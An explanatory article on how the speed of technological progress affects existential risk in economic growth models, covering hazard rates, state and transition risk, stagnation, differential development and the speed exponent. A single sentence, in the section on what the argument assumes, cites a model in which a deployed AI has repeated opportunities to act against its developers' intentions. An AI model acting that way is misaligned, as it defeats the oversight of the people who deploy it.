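# How the speed of technological progress affects existential risk in economic growth models

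## Hazard rates, survival and growth

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence outside human control. Since all of these come from technology, some growth economists have asked whether faster technological progress makes such a catastrophe more likely. In their models, civilisation faces some chance of catastrophe at every moment, and the risk accumulates over time. The chance at each moment can rise or fall with what people invent and what they spend on safety.

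The approach began in environmental economics. In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) modelled a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts a society's consumption to zero, and pointed out that an irreversible catastrophe in effect shortens the society's planning horizon. In *Is Sustainable Growth Optimal?*, Baranzini and Bourguignon (1995) looked for conditions under which the growth path that maximises expected welfare also minimises the risk of catastrophe. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2016) brought the problem into modern growth theory by assuming that research usually makes people richer but occasionally kills them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) moved from individual deaths to the survival of humanity. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk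 would be worth taking for very fast growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) kept the title *Existential Risk and Growth* but built a different model, which focuses on the speed of progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applied the same mathematics to rules that would slow AI companies down.

### The hazard rate and the chance of survival

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let S(t) be the probability that civilisation is still standing at time t. In a short interval dt it loses a fraction δ(t)dt of that probability, so

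dS/dt = −δ(t) S(t), with S(0) = 1.

Dividing both sides by S turns the left side into the rate of change of log S. Adding up from now until a date T then gives log S(T) as minus the sum of all the hazard rates along the way, or

S(T) = exp(−∫ δ(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

The integral of the hazard rate over all future time is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is e to the power of minus X.

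A hazard of 0.1 percent a year, sustained for a century, gives a cumulative risk of 0.1. The chance of surviving the century is exp(−0.1), or about 90.5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, following the economist Nicholas Stern, set the present hazard in their worked example at roughly 0.1 percent a year, though the evidence for this figure is thin. Adding the yearly risks would give a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, which is too high because the hazard in later decades matters only if civilisation has survived the earlier ones. The error grows as risks get larger. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A 75 percent chance requires a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

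Cumulative risk, X, can therefore exceed one, unlike a probability. It is also easier to work with, because risks from different periods add. Reducing X by 0.1 multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.105, regardless of the other dangers.

These models mostly exclude asteroids and other natural dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year, and they count only human-caused catastrophes. Aschenbrenner, writing alone, also counts only these. "Survival" in these models therefore means that humanity never destroys itself, even if a natural disaster eventually ends it.

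### When long-run survival is possible

If the hazard rate stays at any fixed level above zero, cumulative risk grows without limit and the probability of survival goes to zero. At 0.1 percent a year, the expected time until an existential catastrophe is a thousand years.

A falling hazard may not be enough either. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and declines in proportion to 1/t, falling to half its initial value after one century and a third after two. It approaches zero so slowly that the sum of all the hazards grows without limit, like the logarithm of time. If the hazard instead declines in proportion to 1/t², falling to a quarter of its initial value after one century and a ninth after two, the sum converges to 0.1.

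| Hazard, starting at 0.1% a year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Never ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90.5% | 36.8% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t | 93.3% | 78.7% | 39.8% | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t² | 95.1% | 91.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that a hazard rate that falls over time like t^(−κ) leaves a chance of permanent survival only if κ is greater than one. A hazard rate that shrinks by a constant percentage each year also leaves a chance, because it eventually falls faster than any power of t.

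A civilisation on the middle row of the table is doomed in the mathematical sense, but it has a 40 percent chance of lasting a million years, which most people would call a long future. Whether a civilisation is doomed in this sense depends on the hazard rate in the very distant future, which nobody can observe. The condition does show that a society facing a sizeable hazard today can have a long future only if the hazard falls a great deal. The time of perils hypothesis holds that it will, provided civilisation gets through the present danger. Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have all held some form of this hypothesis.

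### Consumption against safety

Safety costs something. A society can forgo a dangerous technology or pay for laboratory inspections and disease surveillance, and either way it consumes less. To work out how much it should give up, economists imagine a planner, a single decision maker who chooses policy to make expected welfare as high as possible, and they need a formula for how welfare depends on consumption, c. Nearly all of this literature uses one with constant curvature:

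u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however much people consume. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, though it rises very slowly with consumption. The constant ū is needed because economists set the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term in the formula is negative, so without a positive ū, being alive would have lower utility than being dead at every level of consumption.

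From this formula comes the most important economic mechanism in the field. Jones measures the value of a year of life as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c),

where u′(c) is the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption. In words, v is the welfare from a year alive, converted into consumption and expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States Jones takes a year of life to be worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person to be around $40,000, which makes v about 6. Setting today's consumption at 1 and working the formula through for γ = 2 gives v = 7c − 1. Doubling consumption then raises the value of a year of life from 6 years' consumption to 13, and a tenfold increase raises it to 69. With logarithmic utility the same changes raise it only to 6.7 and 8.3. When γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the ratio does not move at all: at γ = 1/2 a year of life is worth two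 years' consumption to rich and poor alike.

When γ is 1 or above, a richer society will give up a larger share of its income for the same reduction in danger, because another car adds little to its welfare while life itself is worth no less. The richer society need not be more far-sighted or altruistic than a poor one. Aschenbrenner stresses that for γ above 1 this happens at any discount rate. The strength of the effect depends on γ, which is why so many results in these models change qualitatively when γ passes 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 in their main example.

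### Discounting

The planner in these models also gives less weight to later welfare. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's version she maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt,

where C is consumption and ρ, the discount rate, combines impatience with whatever natural extinction risk no policy can remove. At the 2 percent a year that they use, welfare a century from now counts for about 13.5 percent of the same welfare today, and welfare five centuries from now for less than a hundredth of one percent.

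The survival probability S(t) multiplies future welfare just as the discount factor does, so a hazard has the same effect as additional impatience. If welfare and the hazard δ are constant, the whole future is worth one year's welfare divided by ρ + δ, where ρ is the discount rate. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and ρ at 2 percent, the future is worth 47.6 years of welfare, and eliminating the hazard permanently would raise that to 50, a gain of 5 percent. With ρ at 0.01 percent, eliminating the same hazard would raise the value of the future elevenfold, from 909 years of welfare to 10,000. A planner who discounts at ordinary rates therefore has some reason to make sacrifices for safety, but much less than one who cares about distant generations.

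A high discount rate does not always favour taking more risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of growth under transformative AI, includes a model in which consumption raises the hazard rate. An impatient planner in this model cares less about a later extinction, but also less about the wealth that fast growth would bring later.

Cumulative risk involves no discounting. A risk of catastrophe in the year 3000 adds as much to X as an equal risk next year. The planner's optimal policy can therefore differ from the policy that minimizes cumulative risk, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the two never fully coincide. Pressing ahead with a technology can be optimal for the planner even if it raises the chance of extinction.

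### Where technological progress comes from

Growth models differ in whether anyone inside them decides how fast technology advances. In exogenous growth models, the economist instead sets in advance the rate, g, at which the technology level, A, rises, and can vary it to see how risk changes. This exercise leaves out who would change the pace of progress, how, and at what cost.

In a model of endogenous growth, progress results from choices, above all the choice of how many people do research. Jones and Aschenbrenner both use an equation of this form for the production of ideas:

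dA/dt = R^λ A^φ.

Here R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of new ideas. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more, and both authors assume it is below 1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^(1−φ). If the number of researchers is fixed, the denominator keeps rising and growth slows toward zero. Growth can hold steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If researchers are a constant share of a population that grows at rate n, technology grows in the long run at λn/(1−φ). With λ = 1, φ = 1/2 and population growth of 1 percent a year, technology grows at 2 percent a year.

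Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Society's choices affect how advanced technology becomes, but population growth determines its long-run growth rate. If the society in the example permanently doubled its number of researchers, technological growth would at first double to 4 percent, then fall back towards 2 percent, and technology would end up four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. If φ were 1, the growth rate would stay higher permanently.

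Where society also chooses which kind of technology its researchers improve, economists speak of directed technical change. The main models compare as follows.

| Model | Path of technology | What society decides |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, *Life and Growth*, simple version | A fixed gain for each generation that does research | Whether to do research or stop |
| Jones, *Life and Growth*, fuller version | Semi-endogenous and directed | How many researchers to have, and how to divide researchers and workers between consumption and life-saving |
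| Aschenbrenner | Semi-endogenous and directed | The same, with the survival of humanity in place of individual lives |
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, simple version | A given rate of growth while the AI runs | How long to run it |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Exogenous | How much consumption to give up for safety |
| Gan | Computing power grows exogenously; the pace of AI progress depends on its use | How to divide computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research |

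### Four ways to change the pace

Calls to slow technology down can mean different things. A technology level that starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent a year reaches 7.4 after a century.

A level shift temporarily changes the technology in use without changing its later path. For example, governments might ban the use of a tenth of available technology for five years while research continues as before. When the ban ends, the level of technology in use returns to what it would have been without the ban, and it still reaches 7.4 in year 100.

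If a temporary deceleration stops all research for two years and research then resumes at its old pace, every later level of technology arrives two years late. For example, a level of 7.4 due in year 100 arrives in year 102. A temporary acceleration makes later levels arrive earlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe its extreme case, a sudden jump to a higher level followed by normal growth, as a leap forward in time.

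The growth rate may also change permanently. At 1 percent a year, technology reaches 7.4 only in year 200, and society spends twice as long near each level on the way as it would at 2 percent. Technology still reaches every level eventually. In a semi-endogenous model, a permanent change in the growth rate is hard to bring about deliberately, because changing research effort affects the growth rate only temporarily.

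Under stagnation, technology stays at 1 for ever, so the world reaches neither the dangerous higher levels nor any that would have made it safe. Stagnation is safe if the danger comes only from making new discoveries, but it makes catastrophe certain eventually if life at the present level carries even a small constant hazard. A revised version of the paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticises a growing literature for studying the trade-off in settings where stagnation carries no risk.

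In all four cases, technologies arrive in the same order as before. Delaying the tools for engineering viruses while speeding up vaccines can change that order, and it can reduce risk even where a general slowdown would not.

Faster technological progress can raise or lower cumulative risk, depending on whether the hazard rate varies with the level of technology (state risk), the speed at which it advances (transition risk), or society's safety efforts.

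## Risk that depends on how advanced technology is

State risk comes from being at a given level of technology, and it builds up with the time spent there. For example, while countries keep nuclear missiles on alert, there is some chance of an accidental launch every year, and the chance over two years is about twice the chance over one. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state risk and transition risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

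Trammell and Aschenbrenner open their 2024 paper with a model that contains only state risk. The hazard rate depends on the technology level and nothing else:

δ(t) = δ(A(t)), with δ(A) > 0 at every level A.

In this first model, technology A rises exogenously, smoothly and without limit, and nobody chooses how much to spend on safety. The hazard may go up or down as A rises, because each level of A represents all the harmful and protective things people can do at that point. For example, when many people can engineer pathogens, it may also be possible to detect new diseases early and make vaccines quickly.

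### Adding up risk by technology level

Cumulative risk, X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt, is a sum over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main step is to add it up over technology levels instead. Write Ȧ for the speed of progress, dA/dt. In a short time dt technology rises by dA = Ȧ dt, so it takes a time dt = dA/Ȧ to pass through the small range dA. Since technology never stops or falls back, it passes each level exactly once, and substituting for dt gives

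X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ(A) dA, with the integral running from today's level to infinity.

Here Ȧ(A) is the speed of technological progress at level A, and 1/Ȧ(A) is the time civilisation spends there per unit of technology. Each level therefore contributes its hazard multiplied by the time spent at it. Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any range of technology lowers the risk from that range without changing the risk from any other range.

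Suppose a dangerous range of technology levels takes 100 years to cross, at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Crossing it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, and the chance of surviving is about 90.5 percent. Crossing it in 50 years instead adds 0.05 and raises the chance of surviving to about 95.1 percent.

Acceleration lowers total risk in this model even when technology is making the world more dangerous. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 percent a year in one range of technology levels, 0.15 percent in the next, and practically zero after that, and that each of the first two ranges lasts fifty years at normal speed. Cumulative risk is then 0.025 + 0.075 = 0.1. Doubling the speed halves it to 0.05, although the world enters the more dangerous range in year 25 instead of year 50. The chance of catastrophe over the whole passage falls from 9.5 to 4.9 percent, but the chance over the first fifty years rises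 from 2.5 to 4.9 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster growth in such cases may only seem dangerous. The danger is real for people who live only through those first fifty years, and the two economists accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. Caution about technology is usually associated with concern for distant generations instead.

### Stagnation and shorter pauses

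In this model, every level of technology carries some hazard, so catastrophe is eventually certain if technology stagnates and nearly certain if it advances very slowly. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and falls in inverse proportion to technology, which grows at a constant rate g, then the hazard after t years is 0.001 × e^(−gt), and cumulative risk is 0.001/g.

| Growth of technology per year | Cumulative risk | Probability of survival |
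|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| 2% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 36.8% |
| 0 | infinite | 0 |

Returning to earlier technology does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but civilisation would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs and heavy industrialisation again, along with the hazards of biotechnology. If the world repeated this period enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

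A stagnant civilisation could still survive for a long time. If the hazard today were only 0.001 percent a year, a civilisation that stagnated now would have a 99 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and could expect to last a hundred thousand. Someone who cares mostly about the next thousand years might well prefer stagnation to advancing through a period with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

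The result is also of little use for judging a temporary pause. In *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, Web Smith argues against pausing in general because stagnation makes catastrophe certain in the model. But a pause of d years at level A adds only δ(A) × d to the model's cumulative risk, whatever happens at later levels. At 0.1 percent a year, a two-year pause adds 0.002 and would lower a 90.5 percent chance of survival to 90.3 percent. A modest benefit from outside the model could outweigh this small increase in risk.

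In the model, a level shift, such as a temporary ban on using a technology while research continues, can lower risk. If the yearly hazard is 0.15 percent with the technology in use and 0.05 percent without it, a five-year ban lowers cumulative risk by 0.005.

### Why survival requires a time of perils

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that any acceleration lowers cumulative risk if that risk is finite on the present path. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain even with a temporary acceleration, because this removes only a finite amount from an infinite total.

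A permanent acceleration can raise the probability of surviving forever from zero to a positive number. Suppose again that the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and falls in inverse proportion to technology, but that technology starts at 1 and rises by 1 each century. The hazard then falls like 1/t, which is so slow that the total hazard over all time is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology instead follows the path (1 + t/100)², with t in years, the hazard falls like 1/t² and the probability of permanent survival is 90.5 percent. Doubling the original speed would not be enough, because half of an infinite total is still infinite, so the speedup has to keep growing over time.

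Acceleration can therefore improve the chance of permanent survival only if the hazard eventually falls far enough, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. The model gives no reason to expect this, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technology has raised the hazard up to now, advocates of acceleration are relying on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They also note the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence. They defend it by arguing that richer societies choose to spend more on safety, which this first model leaves out.

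### What the argument assumes

The argument that acceleration cannot reduce the chance of permanent survival has four premises:

1. A single index of technology determines the hazard rate.
2. Technologies arrive in the same order at any speed.
3. The hazard at a given level does not depend on how fast technology is advancing.
4. Civilisation will eventually reach every level, unless a catastrophe ends it first.

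The levels of technology and their hazards are therefore fixed, and speed can change only the time spent at each level.

The premise that civilisation reaches every level of technology matters because it rules out avoiding a danger by never reaching it. If risk is counted only up to a fixed date, a leap forward of one year removes this year's hazard but adds a year at a higher level of technology before that date. This lowers the total risk only if the added year is safer than the current one. Natural disasters might impose such a deadline, but the natural hazard is so low that the deadline is probably very distant. The premise is therefore reasonable for someone concerned with the whole future, but poor for someone concerned with this century.

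The assumption that hazard does not depend on speed is harder to accept. An experiment in a virology laboratory may be dangerous only while it is under way. If moving through a range of technology levels twice as fast also doubles the yearly hazard there, acceleration does not reduce the total risk from crossing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit Bostrom's book with an informal version of their point about state risk, but Bostrom was wary of speed where AI was concerned. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks before advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to it.

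The EA Forum entry goes further and suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. This inference is too quick, since nuclear arsenals are human-made and remain dangerous year after year. Even AI may carry both kinds of risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) includes a state risk for AI, arguing that a model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions or to be misused.

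### Safety that improves with time

The premise of a single index fails if anything that makes the world safer runs on its own schedule. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is

δ(t) = A(t)/(1 + t)².

More advanced technology is always more dangerous here. The divisor represents policies and tools that improve safety over time, regardless of how fast other technology advances. An example might be diplomatic trust between nuclear powers, which takes years to build and which faster research would not obviously speed up.

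If technology follows the path A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−1.5). Cumulative risk up to date T is then 2 − 2/√(1 + T), which approaches 2, so the long-run probability of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. If technology follows the faster path A = (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard is (1 + t)^(−0.5). Cumulative risk is then 2√(1 + T) − 2, which grows without limit, so acceleration reduces the long-run probability of survival to zero.

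| Time t | Slow path: technology | Slow path: hazard | Slow path: risk so far | Fast path: technology | Fast path: hazard | Fast path: risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 99 | 10 | 0.001 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 18 |
| No end | no limit | towards 0 | 2 | no limit | towards 0 | infinite |

The earlier argument fails here because the hazard at a given technology level also depends on when civilisation reaches it. The slow civilisation reaches level 10 at time 99, when the hazard is 0.001. The fast one reaches it at about time 3.6, when safety has barely improved and the hazard is about 0.46. The fast civilisation passes through level 10 about 65 times as fast, but the hazard it faces there is about 460 times as high, so it incurs around seven times as much risk at that level.

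Stagnation is also safer here than either path of progress, reversing the original result. If technology stays at 1 forever, the hazard is 1/(1 + t)², cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 36.8 percent. Stagnation is fatal in the original model only because stopping technology also stops every improvement in safety. In reality, halting some kinds of research need not stop those improvements.

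In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, state hazard continues during a pause but shrinks as safety research goes on. In its example, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. If every year of an endless pause reduced the hazard by the same factor, the total hazard over the pause would be slightly less than that of one year at the initial rate. This rate of decline is a scenario assumption that nobody has measured, but any steady percentage decline would make survival possible.

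The counterexample is extreme because its safety measures do not respond to changes in technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that governments would adjust safety policy as technology advanced, and that an optimal adjustment generally restores the case for acceleration. The remaining dispute is over how much safety depends on research and wealth, which acceleration brings forward, and how much it depends on things that need time.

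### Speeding up some technologies and not others

In practice, policies rarely speed up or slow down all technologies at once, so they tend to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls choosing this order deliberately "differential technological development."

In a simple example, a dangerous technology is due in year 20 and a complete defence against it is due in year 50. The hazard is 0.3 percent a year between those dates and zero otherwise.

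| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Cumulative risk | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | year 20 | year 50 | 30 | 0.09 | 91.4% |
| Everything twice as fast | year 10 | year 25 | 15 | 0.045 | 95.6% |
| Everything ten years earlier | year 10 | year 40 | 30 | 0.09 | 91.4% |
| Only the defence ten years earlier | year 20 | year 40 | 20 | 0.06 | 94.2% |
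| Only the danger ten years earlier | year 10 | year 50 | 40 | 0.12 | 88.7% |

Doubling the speed of everything reduces risk because it halves the time between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the defence. Bringing only the defence forward by fifteen years would reduce risk just as much, and it sounds much easier. Moving everything ten years earlier doesn't change the risk, because the ten years it skips were safe. Bringing only the danger forward increases risk, and an AI or biotechnology boom could do that while still counting as faster technological progress in the ordinary sense.

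Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that favouring some technologies may well reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Gan points out that their model has only one dimension of technology, whereas an AI company can move computing power from making its systems more capable to making them safer.

A government can only partly change the order in which technologies are developed. The science behind vaccines also helps people who want to engineer viruses, and a field that advances faster than others may soon need tools that those fields have yet to produce. The more closely technologies depend on one another, the better the single index of technology works as an approximation.

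### When faster progress brings the end forward

If catastrophe is eventually certain, acceleration has no effect on the probability of permanent survival, but it can greatly change how long civilisation lasts. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises in proportion to technology, so that the probability of permanent survival is zero with or without growth. If technology does not grow, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 693 years. That falls to 135 years if technology grows at 2 percent a year, and to 84 years if it grows at 4 percent.

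In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what it is worth to move all progress forward by one year, given that humanity will eventually end. If the end has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun, the advance replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final year's quality, which is a gain if life has improved. If progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gets nothing in exchange. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

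Advancing progress can still be worthwhile when it is uncertain whether humanity's end has a fixed date. Ord calculates that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, an advance is worthwhile in expectation as long as there is more than a 10 percent chance that the date is fixed. He does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he does not think his argument counts against preferring progress to stasis.

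State risk falls between Ord's two cases. A one-year advance brings every later danger forward by a year, but civilisation also skips the hazard of the year it jumps over. Let V be the expected welfare of the whole future, without discounting, and δ₀ the present hazard. For a small advance, the gain per year is approximately

δ₀V − q₀.

The first term is the value of avoiding this year's danger, and the second is the lost year of present life. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, an advance is worth making only if the future is worth more than a thousand years at today's quality of life. If the world is in a time of perils with millions of good years beyond it, the future is easily worth that much. In the example where the hazard rises with technology at 2 percent a year, civilisation can expect to last only about 130 more years, so an advance is worth making only if those years are, on average,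 nearly eight times as good as the present one.

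## Risk that depends on how fast technology advances

Transition risk comes from developing new technology, so it builds up with each advance rather than each year, and it is zero if nobody develops anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as examples work in an advanced virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate.

In 2019, Bostrom illustrated this risk by comparing invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, describes most of the balls drawn so far as beneficial and the rest as shades of grey, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that invariably destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody has drawn one yet. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

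The image fits transition risk best when the harm follows immediately from the draw. An invention that does its damage more slowly can create state risk instead. A cheap recipe for a lethal virus, for example, could endanger the world for decades, and the total danger would depend on how long the recipe circulated before anyone found a defence.

### The speed exponent

With safety policy held fixed, the hazard function that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for transition risk is

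δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ.

Ȧ is again the speed of progress, and the constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α describes how the danger of new technology changes as technology becomes more advanced. At a given level of technology, advancing one percent faster raises the hazard rate by about ζ percent, where ζ (zeta) is the speed exponent. Technology is again exogenous.

Adding up risk by technology level, as for state risk, gives

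X = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ dt = ∫ δ̄ A^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

Faster progress raises the yearly hazard but shortens exposure to it. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time spent in the range, so it multiplies the risk from the range by 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. At ζ = 0, the yearly hazard does not depend on speed, and the formula describes state risk.

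The table shows the effect for a range of technology that adds 0.1 to cumulative risk at normal speed.

| Speed exponent ζ | Risk at half speed | Risk at normal speed | Risk at double speed | Chance of surviving at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 93.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.071 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 86.8% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 81.9% |

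The exponent α helps determine whether civilisation can survive permanently, though it does not change the direction of any of these effects. Suppose ζ is 1 and every doubling of technology adds 0.1 to cumulative risk, which corresponds to α = −1. Cumulative risk then grows without limit as technology keeps doubling, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If α is −2 instead, each doubling adds half as much risk as the one before. The total is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2, and the chance of permanent survival is 81.9 percent. People can therefore keep drawing from the urn forever without being certain to draw a black ball, provided the chance of drawing one falls quickly enough. Speed makes no difference in either example. The case α = −1, ζ = 1 is essentially the "Russian roulette" model from Jones's *Life and Growth*.

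In terms of the growth rate g = Ȧ/A, the function becomes δ = δ̄ · A^(α+ζ) · g^ζ. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if g has long been roughly constant, the growth rate cannot explain a rising hazard. Transition risk can then have grown only if each one percent advance has become more dangerous, which means α + ζ is above zero. If that trend continued indefinitely at steady growth, with no change in safety policy, catastrophe would be certain.

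### Experiments at once or in sequence

Suppose each risky experiment advances technology by one unit, and one experiment a year creates a hazard of 0.001 a year. Ten experiments, run one a year for ten years, add 0.01 to cumulative risk. If all ten take place in the same year, they add 0.01 when ζ is 1, 0.1 when ζ is 2, and about 0.003 when ζ is 0.5.

At ζ = 1, the risk from each experiment does not depend on what other laboratories are doing. Running the same experiments faster makes any catastrophe happen sooner but does not make one more likely.

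A value above 1 means that experiments make one another more dangerous when they overlap, while a value below 1 means that they share some of their danger, so running ten at once is less dangerous than running them one after another.

The exponent ζ can vary with speed. For example, a regulator might have enough staff to review ten experiments a year properly. Up to ten, each additional experiment adds only its own risk, so ζ is 1. Beyond ten, every review becomes more hurried, and the hazard rises faster than the number of experiments. The 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, in a passage reproduced by 2PM, states the condition without a fixed exponent. Faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation," meaning that each additional simultaneous experiment adds more hazard than the last. Since the transition hazard is zero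 when there are no experiments, the average risk per experiment must then increase with speed.

### What could push the exponent up or down

The most obvious reason for ζ to exceed 1 is that people learn from one experiment before they try the next. As an illustration, suppose two laboratories plan similar experiments, each with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, and the first has an even chance of revealing the danger in time to make the second safe. The total risk is about 0.15 percent if the experiments run in sequence and 0.2 percent if they run at the same time. Doubling the speed therefore raises the risk by a third, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.4. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out what follows from different values of ζ, but they assume these values rather than derive them from learning or any other process.

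Institutions may also fail to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI greatly accelerated progress, society would have to handle major challenges much faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error." This is a plausible reason to put ζ above 1 at very high speeds, but it is an assertion, not a model result. Forethought also expects well-aligned superintelligence could solve some of the challenges, which would reduce the effect.

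Economists have modelled the time needed to build defences, though not as a value of ζ. In both the earlier counterexample with the hazard A/(1 + t)² and *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety improves with time. Someone who saw only these models' outcomes might conclude that rapid discovery is dangerous in itself, when the actual problem is that defences have too little time to improve.

The effect of speed can also depend on who is competing and with what resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most intellectual work. Giving every firm more resources always makes the expected arrival earlier, but it raises the conditional risk of doom on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. Faster progress can therefore come with more or less danger,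 depending on the firms' incentives, and no single value of ζ would describe both cases.

There are also reasons for ζ to be below 1. A laboratory that stores live viruses might have a leak whether it runs five experiments this year or ten, but at ten a year it can finish the same programme and close in half the time. Part of the danger of research then depends on how long the research lasts, and the total risk would behave as if ζ were between 0 and 1. This mechanism is easy to model, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not derive their values of ζ from it.

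They do model a related advantage of running experiments at the same time, which is that the experiments can share some protection. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can protect against many biological experiments at once, so it costs less per experiment when they overlap. Protective equipment offers no such saving if every laboratory needs its own. In their model, this advantage works through society's spending on safety and doesn't change ζ.

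Trammell is now studying how far research depends on experiments that have to happen one after another, and how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect the risk of catastrophe, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where he works. If each experiment depends on the results of the last, automating research cannot make them all happen at once.

### The growth rate with the lowest risk

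If both kinds of risk exist, a higher speed can reduce one while increasing the other. The simplest hazard function that includes both is

δ = a + b·g^ζ,

where g is the growth rate of technology, a is the state hazard and b·g^ζ is the transition hazard. Suppose civilisation has to cross a fixed range of technology, at the end of which technology is F times as advanced as at the start. At a steady growth rate this takes (log F)/g years, so cumulative risk over the range is

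X = log F × (a/g + b·g^(ζ−1)).

The first term, from state risk, always falls with faster growth. The second, from transition risk, also falls if ζ is below 1, so the formula sets no limit on how fast growth can safely be. If ζ equals 1, the second term is constant, so faster growth still lowers total risk, but never below the level of transition risk. If ζ is above 1, the second term rises with growth and eventually exceeds the first.

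To find the lowest point, set the derivative with respect to g equal to zero. This gives −a/g² + (ζ−1)b·g^(ζ−2) = 0, and so

g* = (a/((ζ−1)b))^(1/ζ).

At the risk-minimising growth rate g*, the transition hazard equals a/(ζ−1). When ζ is 2, the two hazards are equal at g*, so growth is too fast to minimise risk if the transition hazard is larger and too slow if the state hazard is larger.

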